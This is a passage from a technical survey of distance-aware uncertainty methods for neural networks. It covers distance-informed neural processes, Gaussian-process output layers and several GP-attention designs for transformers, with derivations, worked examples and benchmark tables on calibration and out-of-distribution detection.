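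The distance-informed neural process (DNP) summarises the context in two ways. A global latent variable, a random vector whose distribution the network predicts, describes the context as a whole. A local latent variable describes the target's relation to individual context examples. To obtain it, an encoder $h$ maps each input to an embedding $u = h(x)$, and the target gives context example $c$ the attention weight

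$$a_c = \frac{e^{-\|u_t-u_c\|/\sqrt{d_u}}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\|u_t-u_{c'}\|/\sqrt{d_u}}},$$

where $d_u$ is the number of coordinates in an embedding. The weights then combine the latent distributions that the network has predicted for the context examples. A decoder makes the final prediction from both latent variables and the target's own embedding.

Since the encoder need not contain attention or shortcuts, DNP constrains its weight matrices directly. If $s_l$ and $t_l$ are the smallest and largest singular values of layer $l$, training adds a multiple of the penalty

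$$\sum_l \Bigl([\lambda_1 - s_l]_+^2 + [t_l - \lambda_2]_+^2\Bigr),$$

where $[a]_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and 0 otherwise, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$. A layer with singular values of 1.5 and 0.05 has a penalty of $0.5^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.2525$. An iterative algorithm estimates the extreme singular values in about five to ten rounds, which avoids a full decomposition at every step. The activation function must have a lower bound too, so the encoder replaces ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope.

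The guarantee is weak even when training meets both limits. The regression encoder has three weight matrices. If each matrix shrinks distances to a tenth, and two Leaky ReLU steps each multiply them by 0.01, a common default slope, the distances between embeddings are only $10^{-7}$ of the original distances.

Layers that reduce the dimension have no lower bound, but their penalty can still be zero. The matrix $(1 \;\; 0)$ discards the second coordinate, yet its only singular value is 1, so its penalty is zero. For images, DNP uses VGG-16, a convolutional network without shortcuts, to turn 3,072 pixel values into 512 features, and then projects these to 256. By the theorem about dimensions, this encoder cannot be bi-Lipschitz. Venkataramanan and Denzler call their constraint approximate and suggest that this is why DNP is sometimes overconfident.

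### How the attention weights respond to distance

Venkataramanan and Denzler expect the attention weights to approach zero when a target is far from the context, which would return the local variable to an uninformative distribution. Softmax weights cannot all approach zero, because they always sum to 1. For context embeddings at 0 and 1 on a line, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73 whether the target is at 2 or at 1,000.

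The weights can still carry information about distance in other directions. Suppose two context embeddings lie at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$ and belong to different classes. A target at $(0,0)$ has weights of 0.999 and 0.001. A target at $(0,100)$ is about equally far from both embeddings, so its weights are 0.59 and 0.41, and the local variable mixes the two classes, which should make the prediction less certain. The attention weights therefore reflect only some kinds of unfamiliarity, even if the encoder preserves every distance exactly.

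### What DNP's experiments measured

On CIFAR-10, DNP was nearly as accurate as an ordinary VGG-16 classifier and detected OOD images much better. The attentive neural process in the table is an earlier model that uses learned attention without preserving distances.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR against SVHN | AUPR against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 92.1% | 0.032 | 0.763 | 0.810 |
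| Attentive neural process | 90.4% | 0.020 | 0.937 | 0.871 |
| DNP | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.971 | 0.906 |

On CIFAR-100, DNP's ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary classifier, and its AUPR against CIFAR-10 was 0.806, compared with 0.706. A prediction took 6.7 milliseconds instead of 3.5 on CIFAR-10, and the model needs the context images at test time.

Unlike the SNGP and LRFormer experiments, one ablation comes close to isolating the effect of the lower Lipschitz bound. It compares DNP models trained on CIFAR-10 with different constraints, using CIFAR-100 as the OOD set.

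| Constraint on the encoder | Accuracy | ECE | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 0.042 | 0.8785 |
| Two-sided gradient penalty | 90.9% | 0.032 | 0.8892 |
| Orthogonal regularisation | 91.0% | 0.034 | 0.8864 |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 91.4% | 0.015 | 0.8973 |
| Limits on both extreme singular values | 92.0% | 0.011 | 0.9058 |

Spectral norm regularisation discourages large singular values and accounts for most of the improvement, including a gain of 0.0188 in AUPR. Also constraining the smallest singular values adds another 0.0085. Raising $\lambda_2$ from 1 to 1.2, a modest change, lowers the AUPR by 0.0122, which is more than that second gain. The chosen limits also have the highest AUPR of all the combinations tested, so choosing them on these results would exaggerate the benefit.

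Preserving distances more strictly made the results worse. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the AUPR to 0.8843. Setting both limits to 1, which pushes every layer to preserve distances exactly where its dimensions allow, gave an AUPR of 0.8873 and an ECE of 0.031. Venkataramanan and Denzler attribute the decline to a loss of flexibility. Liu and colleagues gave the same trade-off as a reason for a loose bound in SNGP.

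Other ablations suggest that the distance-based attention matters more for calibration than for OOD detection. Replacing it with dot-product attention raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.018 and lowered the AUPR from 0.9058 to 0.8962. With only the global latent variable, the ECE rose to 0.046 but the AUPR barely changed, at 0.9059. The decoder may still have received the constrained embedding in that version, which would explain why removing the local variable did not worsen OOD detection.

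The penalty also helped on regression problems, where the inputs are simple enough for straight-line distance to be meaningful. Adding it to a convolutional neural process reduced the calibration error on smooth random functions from 0.190 to 0.073. Venkataramanan and Denzler also trained models on simulated predator and prey populations and tested them on historical records of hares and lynxes. DNP's log-likelihood on the real data was $-2.97$, compared with $-4.90$ for the next best neural process.

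Straight-line distance can still be the wrong measure for simple inputs. If a function repeats every 10 units, observations at 0 reveal its value at 100, so a model should be confident there despite the distance. *Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) estimates the frequencies present in the context and adds matching sine and cosine features to the embeddings, which brings distant inputs at the same point in the cycle closer together. On periodic functions, this raised the log-likelihood of a transformer neural process from $-0.35$ to 1.12. The model also keeps the ordinary embedding, so it can still tell these inputs apart when their distance matters.

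## Gaussian processes in transformers without the bi-Lipschitz guarantee

A transformer can use a Gaussian process (GP) without satisfying the bi-Lipschitz condition. One approach puts a GP layer on top of the transformer and relies on training or pretraining to produce features whose distances are informative. Another puts a GP inside the attention layers by treating attention weights as kernel values. Neither approach guarantees that an unfamiliar input has features far from those of the training data.

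### A GP layer on learned features

A GP layer on top of a transformer leaves the attention layers unchanged, so it works with any pretrained model, such as BERT in the CLINC experiment. It also needs only one pass through the transformer.

*Self-Attention through Kernel-Eigen Pair Sparse Variational Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested two output layers of this kind on seven-layer vision transformers. Stochastic variational deep kernel learning (SV-DKL) first trains the transformer, then adds a GP layer with inducing points and fine-tunes the whole model. The last-layer Laplace approximation keeps the ordinary dense output layer and gives its weights a normal distribution. This is equivalent to a GP whose kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors.

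| Training data and OOD set | Ordinary transformer, AUROC | SV-DKL, AUROC | Last-layer Laplace, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.866 | 0.755 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.815 | 0.768 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.728 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.654 |

Both layers worsened OOD detection in every test, including two further tests with photographs of scenes. Yet SV-DKL cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.310 to 0.016 without lowering accuracy. A general drop in confidence could produce this improvement without helping OOD detection. Feature collapse in the transformer could explain the lower AUROCs, but Chen and colleagues did not measure feature distances.

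The effect on OOD detection depends on the set-up. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, ranked six single-model methods on six OOD tasks, and the last-layer Laplace approximation had the best average rank. Their transformers used a different kind of attention, and their uncertainty score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

SNGP also had mixed effects in a more recent comparison. In *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same transformer and training schedule for every method. SNGP lowered the ECE on SVHN from 0.030 to 0.017, but only from 0.065 to 0.063 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.135 to 0.132 on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, reached 0.027, 0.062 and 0.127 respectively. Mahfoozi and colleagues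 describe SNGP as a GP output layer with spectral normalisation of the network's weights, but do not specify which transformer layers they normalised or what bound they used.

### Attention as a GP prediction

Kernel attention replaces the softmax weights with kernel values. The output for token $i$ is

$$\sum_j \kappa(q_i, k_j)\,v_j,$$

where $q_i$ is its query and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$. A GP's mean has the same form: it is a sum of kernel values between a test point and the training points, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the labels. Kernel attention therefore computes a GP mean if the queries are the test points, the keys are the training points and the values are the coefficients. Each coordinate of the attention output then has a normal distribution, and the usual GP formula gives its variance.

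In self-attention, however, the GP's "training points" are the tokens of the current input. Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, give the covariance of the outputs as

$$K - K(K + s^2 I)^{-1}K,$$

where $K$ contains the kernel values between the tokens and $s^2$ is the noise variance. The formula requires equal query and key matrices, so every query coincides with the key of its own token. With an RBF kernel of unit amplitude and $s^2 = 0.1$, observing a point directly reduces its variance to $0.1/1.1 = 0.09$, and further observations can only reduce it more. No token can have a variance above 0.09, however unfamiliar the input is. In the earlier example, 0.09 was the variance at a training point.

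This variance measures how much a token differs from the other tokens in the same input. If all 256 patches of an image have the same query, each has a variance of $0.1/256.1$, or about 0.0004. A uniform image therefore has very low variance even if the training set contains nothing like it.

Mahfoozi and colleagues use this form of covariance with random features, and one of their tests fits this interpretation. They added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a photograph of a bird. The variance rose mainly around the altered patches, whether these were on the bird or in the background. This shows that the variance can locate a local disturbance, but not whether the variance rises when the whole image is unfamiliar.

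### Sparse GP attention

Chen and Li developed sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA), which can compare tokens with points learned from the training data. Their first version used the current input's keys as inducing points and learned a covariance $S$ for the function values there. With equal queries and keys, all the kernel matrices in the variance formula are the same, and the covariance reduces to

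$$K + K\bigl(K^{-1}SK^{-1} - K^{-1}\bigr)K = S.$$

This version no longer uses a kernel. The network computes $S$ from the input with a learned linear map, so nothing ensures that the variance rises with distance from the training data. Its running time is proportional to the cube of the number of tokens, and it reached only 64.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The version that Chen and Li recommend, "decoupled" SGPA, adds a set of global keys to each attention head. These are learned during training and shared by all inputs. With the subscript $g$ for the global keys, the covariance is

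$$\Sigma = K_{qq} + K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}(S_g - K_{gg})K_{gg}^{-1}K_{gq}.$$

This is DUE's variance formula with the global keys as inducing points, so with an RBF kernel the variance approaches the kernel's amplitude far from all the global keys. Of the GP-attention designs in this section, decoupled SGPA comes closest to measuring distance from the training data, but its distances are between queries, which depend on all the earlier layers.

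The mean combines attention to the current tokens, marked $a$, with a fixed contribution from the global keys:

$$m = K_{qa}v_a - K_{qg}K_{gg}^{-1}K_{ga}v_a + K_{qg}v_g.$$

When a query coincides with a global key, the first two terms cancel, so the other tokens do not affect the mean. Context can therefore affect the layer's output only when the query differs from every global key, which is also when the variance tends to be higher.

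For text, Chen and Li used an exponential kernel instead of the RBF kernel. In one dimension with unit settings, it is $e^{xx'}$. If the function value at a global key $z$ is known exactly, the variance at a query $x$ is

$$e^{x^2}\bigl(1 - e^{-(x-z)^2}\bigr).$$

The second factor rises with the query's distance from the key, but the first depends only on the query's size. For a key at 2, the variance is 0.98 for a query at 0 and about 5,100 for a query at 3, although the query at 3 is closer. With this kernel, a query can have high variance just because it is large.

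### The cost of sampling

The variance in one SGPA layer affects everything that follows, and no simple formula describes how a normal distribution changes through the later nonlinear layers. SGPA therefore samples a random output at each attention layer and passes it on. Chen and Li do this 10 times per prediction and average the results. The 10 runs can share only the computation before the first random output, so a prediction takes almost as much work as 10 forward passes.

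For $n$ tokens and $M$ global keys, each head takes time proportional to $n^2M$, compared with $n^2$ for ordinary attention. Inverting the $M \times M$ matrix adds time proportional to $M^3$, but the model can do this once and reuse the result. Chen and Li used 32 global keys per head for images, 50 for film reviews and 5 for short sentences.

With 10 samples, the GP transformer took 0.986 seconds to make predictions for 200 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.234 for Monte Carlo dropout. Halving the number of global keys to 16 reduced the time to 0.807 seconds without much loss of accuracy. For these timings, the sampling ignored correlations between tokens, which avoided another slow matrix operation. Training took 139 seconds per epoch, compared with 31 for a transformer without the GP.

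### Sparse GP attention compared with SNGP

Chen and Li trained all their models from scratch and used 10 samples for SNGP as well. The next table gives results without data augmentation. The baseline is a transformer with kernel attention but no GP.

| Training data and measure | Kernel attention | SNGP | SGPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
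| CIFAR-10, AUROC against SVHN | 0.748 | 0.714 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 52.2% | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.406 | 0.245 | 0.173 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC against SVHN | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.645 |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC against CIFAR-10 | 0.636 | 0.645 | 0.671 |

SGPA was better calibrated than SNGP and better at detecting near-OOD images. For both training sets, it did worse than the transformer without a GP on house numbers, the far-OOD set, where a variance that rises with distance should help most. On IMDB film reviews, SGPA had an ECE of 0.022, compared with 0.065 for SNGP and 0.052 for the baseline.

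With data augmentation, SGPA lost its calibration advantage over SNGP, whose ECE was slightly lower on both CIFAR-10 (0.008 against 0.009) and CIFAR-100 (0.025 against 0.036). SGPA was still more accurate, by 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100, and had a higher AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-100 from SVHN (0.812 against 0.762).

Chen and Li leave ordinary dot-product attention out of their main comparison because kernel attention did better on most tasks. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, however, the ordinary transformer had higher accuracy than SGPA (89.0 against 84.8 per cent) and a higher AUROC against CIFAR-100 (0.825 against 0.801), although its ECE was much worse, at 0.153. In that case, replacing the attention layer lowered OOD detection performance by more than the GP raised it.

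SGPA cannot use existing pretrained transformers directly, because their weights were trained for dot-product attention. Chen and Li lacked the resources to pretrain SGPA themselves. A GP output layer can be added to an existing pretrained transformer.

### Whether queries and keys must match

Tying the query and key matrices makes attention less flexible. Suppose two tokens have the values 1 and 2, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 1. With an RBF kernel, the first token's query is 2 and matches the second token's key exactly, so the first token's attention weight on the second is 1. The second token's query is 4 and the first token's key is 1, so the second token's attention weight on the first is 0.011. If the query and key weights were tied, these two attention weights would be equal. Bui and colleagues report that this constraint significantly reduces performance.

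The query and key matrices need to be equal only if each token must correspond to a single point. Research on GP attention usually justifies this constraint by saying that a covariance matrix must be symmetric. But a GP requires symmetry only in the kernel, not in the matrix of kernel values between test points and training points, which need not even be square. If queries and keys are treated as different points in one space, the GP formulas hold with different query and key matrices.

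Bui and colleagues' correlated GP transformer uses two points per token. It starts with one GP, $z_o$, and defines separate functions for queries and keys:

$$z_q(x) = \sigma_q\,z_o(xW_Q), \qquad z_k(x) = \sigma_k\,z_o(xW_K).$$

The covariance between $z_q(x)$ and $z_k(x')$ is $\sigma_q\sigma_k\,\kappa_o(xW_Q, x'W_K)$, where $\kappa_o$ is the kernel of $z_o$. Swapping the two tokens changes this covariance. By this definition, the two functions are jointly Gaussian because both consist of rescaled values of the same GP, although Bui and colleagues say they are not.

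The model predicts the query function in two steps. It first uses the observed key values to predict the values of $z_o$ at a set of latent points, then uses those to predict the queries. Training adds a likelihood term to the classification loss to balance low uncertainty in the attention outputs against good classification. The full version's running time is cubic in the number of tokens, which a sparse approximation avoids. Bui and colleagues report better predictive performance than earlier GP-based transformers on several vision and language benchmarks.

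### Two GPs from one attention matrix

Chen and colleagues keep the asymmetry in a different way. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) explains that their method, KEP-SVGP, bases one GP on $KK^\top$ and another on $K^\top K$, which are both symmetric for any matrix $K$. The two GPs use the left and right singular vectors of the attention matrix, and the layer adds or concatenates their outputs.

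KEP-SVGP keeps only the $s$ largest singular values and inverts a diagonal matrix. Computation time is proportional to $ns^2$ for text, where the layer adds the two outputs, and to $n^2s$ for images, where it concatenates them. By default, KEP-SVGP replaces only the last attention layer. Predictions still rely on random samples, but the earlier layers need to run only once.

With the same architectures, an epoch on IMDB took 32 seconds for KEP-SVGP, 1,662 for SGPA and 17 for an ordinary transformer. On CIFAR-10, the times were 31, 137 and 30 seconds.

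The smaller cost comes with a variance that behaves differently from a standard GP's. Let $e$ be a token's projection onto the $s$ directions for one of the two GPs, $\Lambda$ the diagonal matrix of singular values and $S$ the learned covariance. The variance is

$$e^\top\Lambda^{-1}S\,\Lambda^{-1}e.$$

With $\Lambda = I$ and $S = 0.1\,I$, a token with $e = (1, 0)$ has variance 0.1, and one with $e = (0.1, 0)$ has variance 0.001. A token with no component in the chosen directions has zero variance. An RBF GP's variance is highest far from the data, but here an unfamiliar token can have zero variance if the projection discards what makes it unusual.

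KEP-SVGP nevertheless detected OOD images better than the ordinary transformer in five of six tests. AUROC rose from 0.758 to 0.800 for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and from 0.875 to 0.915 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes. It fell from 0.866 to 0.848 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The gains on near-OOD images were below 0.01. Chen and colleagues' main comparisons do not include SNGP.

Calibration improved less than with simpler methods. The table compares KEP-SVGP with temperature scaling. CoLA is a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical.

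| Data | Ordinary transformer, ECE | Temperature scaling, ECE | KEP-SVGP, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.310 | 0.174 | 0.278 |
| IMDB | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| CoLA | 0.238 | 0.190 | 0.159 |

KEP-SVGP also improved accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot do. It was 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary transformer on all three data sets where Chen and colleagues measured accuracy.

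An ablation on CoLA supports the use of two different GPs. In a two-layer transformer with KEP-SVGP in both layers, the ECE was 0.161 with both GPs, while adding either GP to itself instead gave 0.219 or 0.190. Using KEP-SVGP in both attention layers did not improve on using it only in the last.

### Random-feature GP attention

Mahfoozi and colleagues reduce the cost for long inputs by approximating the kernel with random features, as SNGP's output layer does. Let $\phi_q$ be the features of a query and $\Phi_K$ the matrix with one row of features per key. The variance becomes

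$$s^2\,\phi_q^\top\bigl(\Phi_K^\top\Phi_K + s^2I\bigr)^{-1}\phi_q.$$

With $M$ features, the matrix to invert is $M \times M$, so the total time is proportional to $nM^2$, which is linear in the number of tokens $n$. In a test with 24 gigabytes of memory, this layer, called RFF-GPA, handled 4,096 tokens. SGPA ran out of memory beyond 1,024 tokens and the sparse correlated GP beyond 512.

The keys again come from the current input, so the variance is still at most $s^2/(1+s^2)$. Because there are only $M$ features, the variance summed over all $n$ tokens is also at most $s^2M$, so the average per token is at most $s^2M/n$. With 64 features, 256 tokens and $s^2 = 0.1$, the average cannot exceed 0.025. This limit falls as the input gets longer, whatever the input contains. RFF-GPA also redraws the frequencies of its random features, which adds variation between predictions that these limits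 do not cover.

Mahfoozi and colleagues describe their method as needing a single forward pass, but in their experiments on corrupted images they average 10 samples for each GP-attention model and use one pass for SNGP and the ordinary transformer. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come from averaging.

| Data and measure | Ordinary transformer | SNGP | SGPA | RFF-GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
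| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 71.5% | 72.7% | 66.5% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.065 | 0.063 | 0.025 | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-10, ECE at the worst corruption level | 0.209 | 0.207 | 0.161 | 0.160 |
| SVHN, ECE | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| SST-2, ECE | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| Hyperpartisan, ECE | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.123 |

RFF-GPA had a lower ECE than SNGP on five of the six ordinary test sets in the study. The exception was Hyperpartisan, a small collection of news articles labelled for political bias, where the two differed by a negligible 0.001. RFF-GPA was also the most accurate method at every level of image corruption. SGPA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11 percentage points lower in this study than in Chen and Li's own experiment, which used larger image patches and twice as many global keys. The study did not test OOD detection, so it cannot show whether the variance helps to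 recognise images from unknown classes.

Mahfoozi and colleagues also applied random features to the correlated GP, which allows different query and key matrices. This lowered the ECE on two of the three text data sets, from 0.123 to 0.111 on Hyperpartisan and from 0.105 to 0.101 on SST-2. On CIFAR-10, it raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.066 and lowered accuracy to 73.7 per cent.

The variance formula for this version omits uncertainty about the latent values, because it treats them as known once the model has predicted them from the keys. Suppose a query coincides with the only latent point, all the keys are far away, the amplitude is 1 and $s^2 = 0.1$. The formula gives a variance of 0.09. Adding the uncertainty about the latent value raises it to 0.92, which is close to the maximum, as it should be when the keys provide no information about the query.

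### Adding distance preservation to GP attention

Chen and Li acknowledge that it is hard to know how the kernel in a deep SGPA network measures similarity. They argue that the variance will still rise for inputs very different from the training data, even where the mean is unreliable. The variance will do so only if the earlier layers map such inputs far from the global keys.

They suggest adding SNGP's distance-preserving technique for data where straight-line distance is meaningful, and say that it would be easy to integrate. Spectral normalisation would not be enough, however, because kernel attention has no finite Lipschitz constant even with an RBF kernel. Take two scalar tokens, $t$ and $t+1$, with all weights equal to 1. The slope of the first output with respect to the first token is

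$$1 + e^{-1/2}(t+1).$$

The slope is about 62 for $t = 99$ and about 608 for $t = 999$. L2 attention avoids this growth because its weights sum to 1, so a change in the weights affects the output only through the differences between values. In kernel attention, the weights can have any sum, so the effect also depends on the values' absolute size.

The missing normalisation also makes it easy for a block to map different inputs to the same output. If 100 tokens all equal $x$, each kernel weight is 1 and the layer adds up 100 copies of the same value. With a value weight of $-0.01$ and a shortcut connection, every output is $x - 100 \times 0.01x = 0$, whatever $x$ is. A spectral-norm limit of 0.95 would leave this weight unchanged, because its norm is only 0.01.
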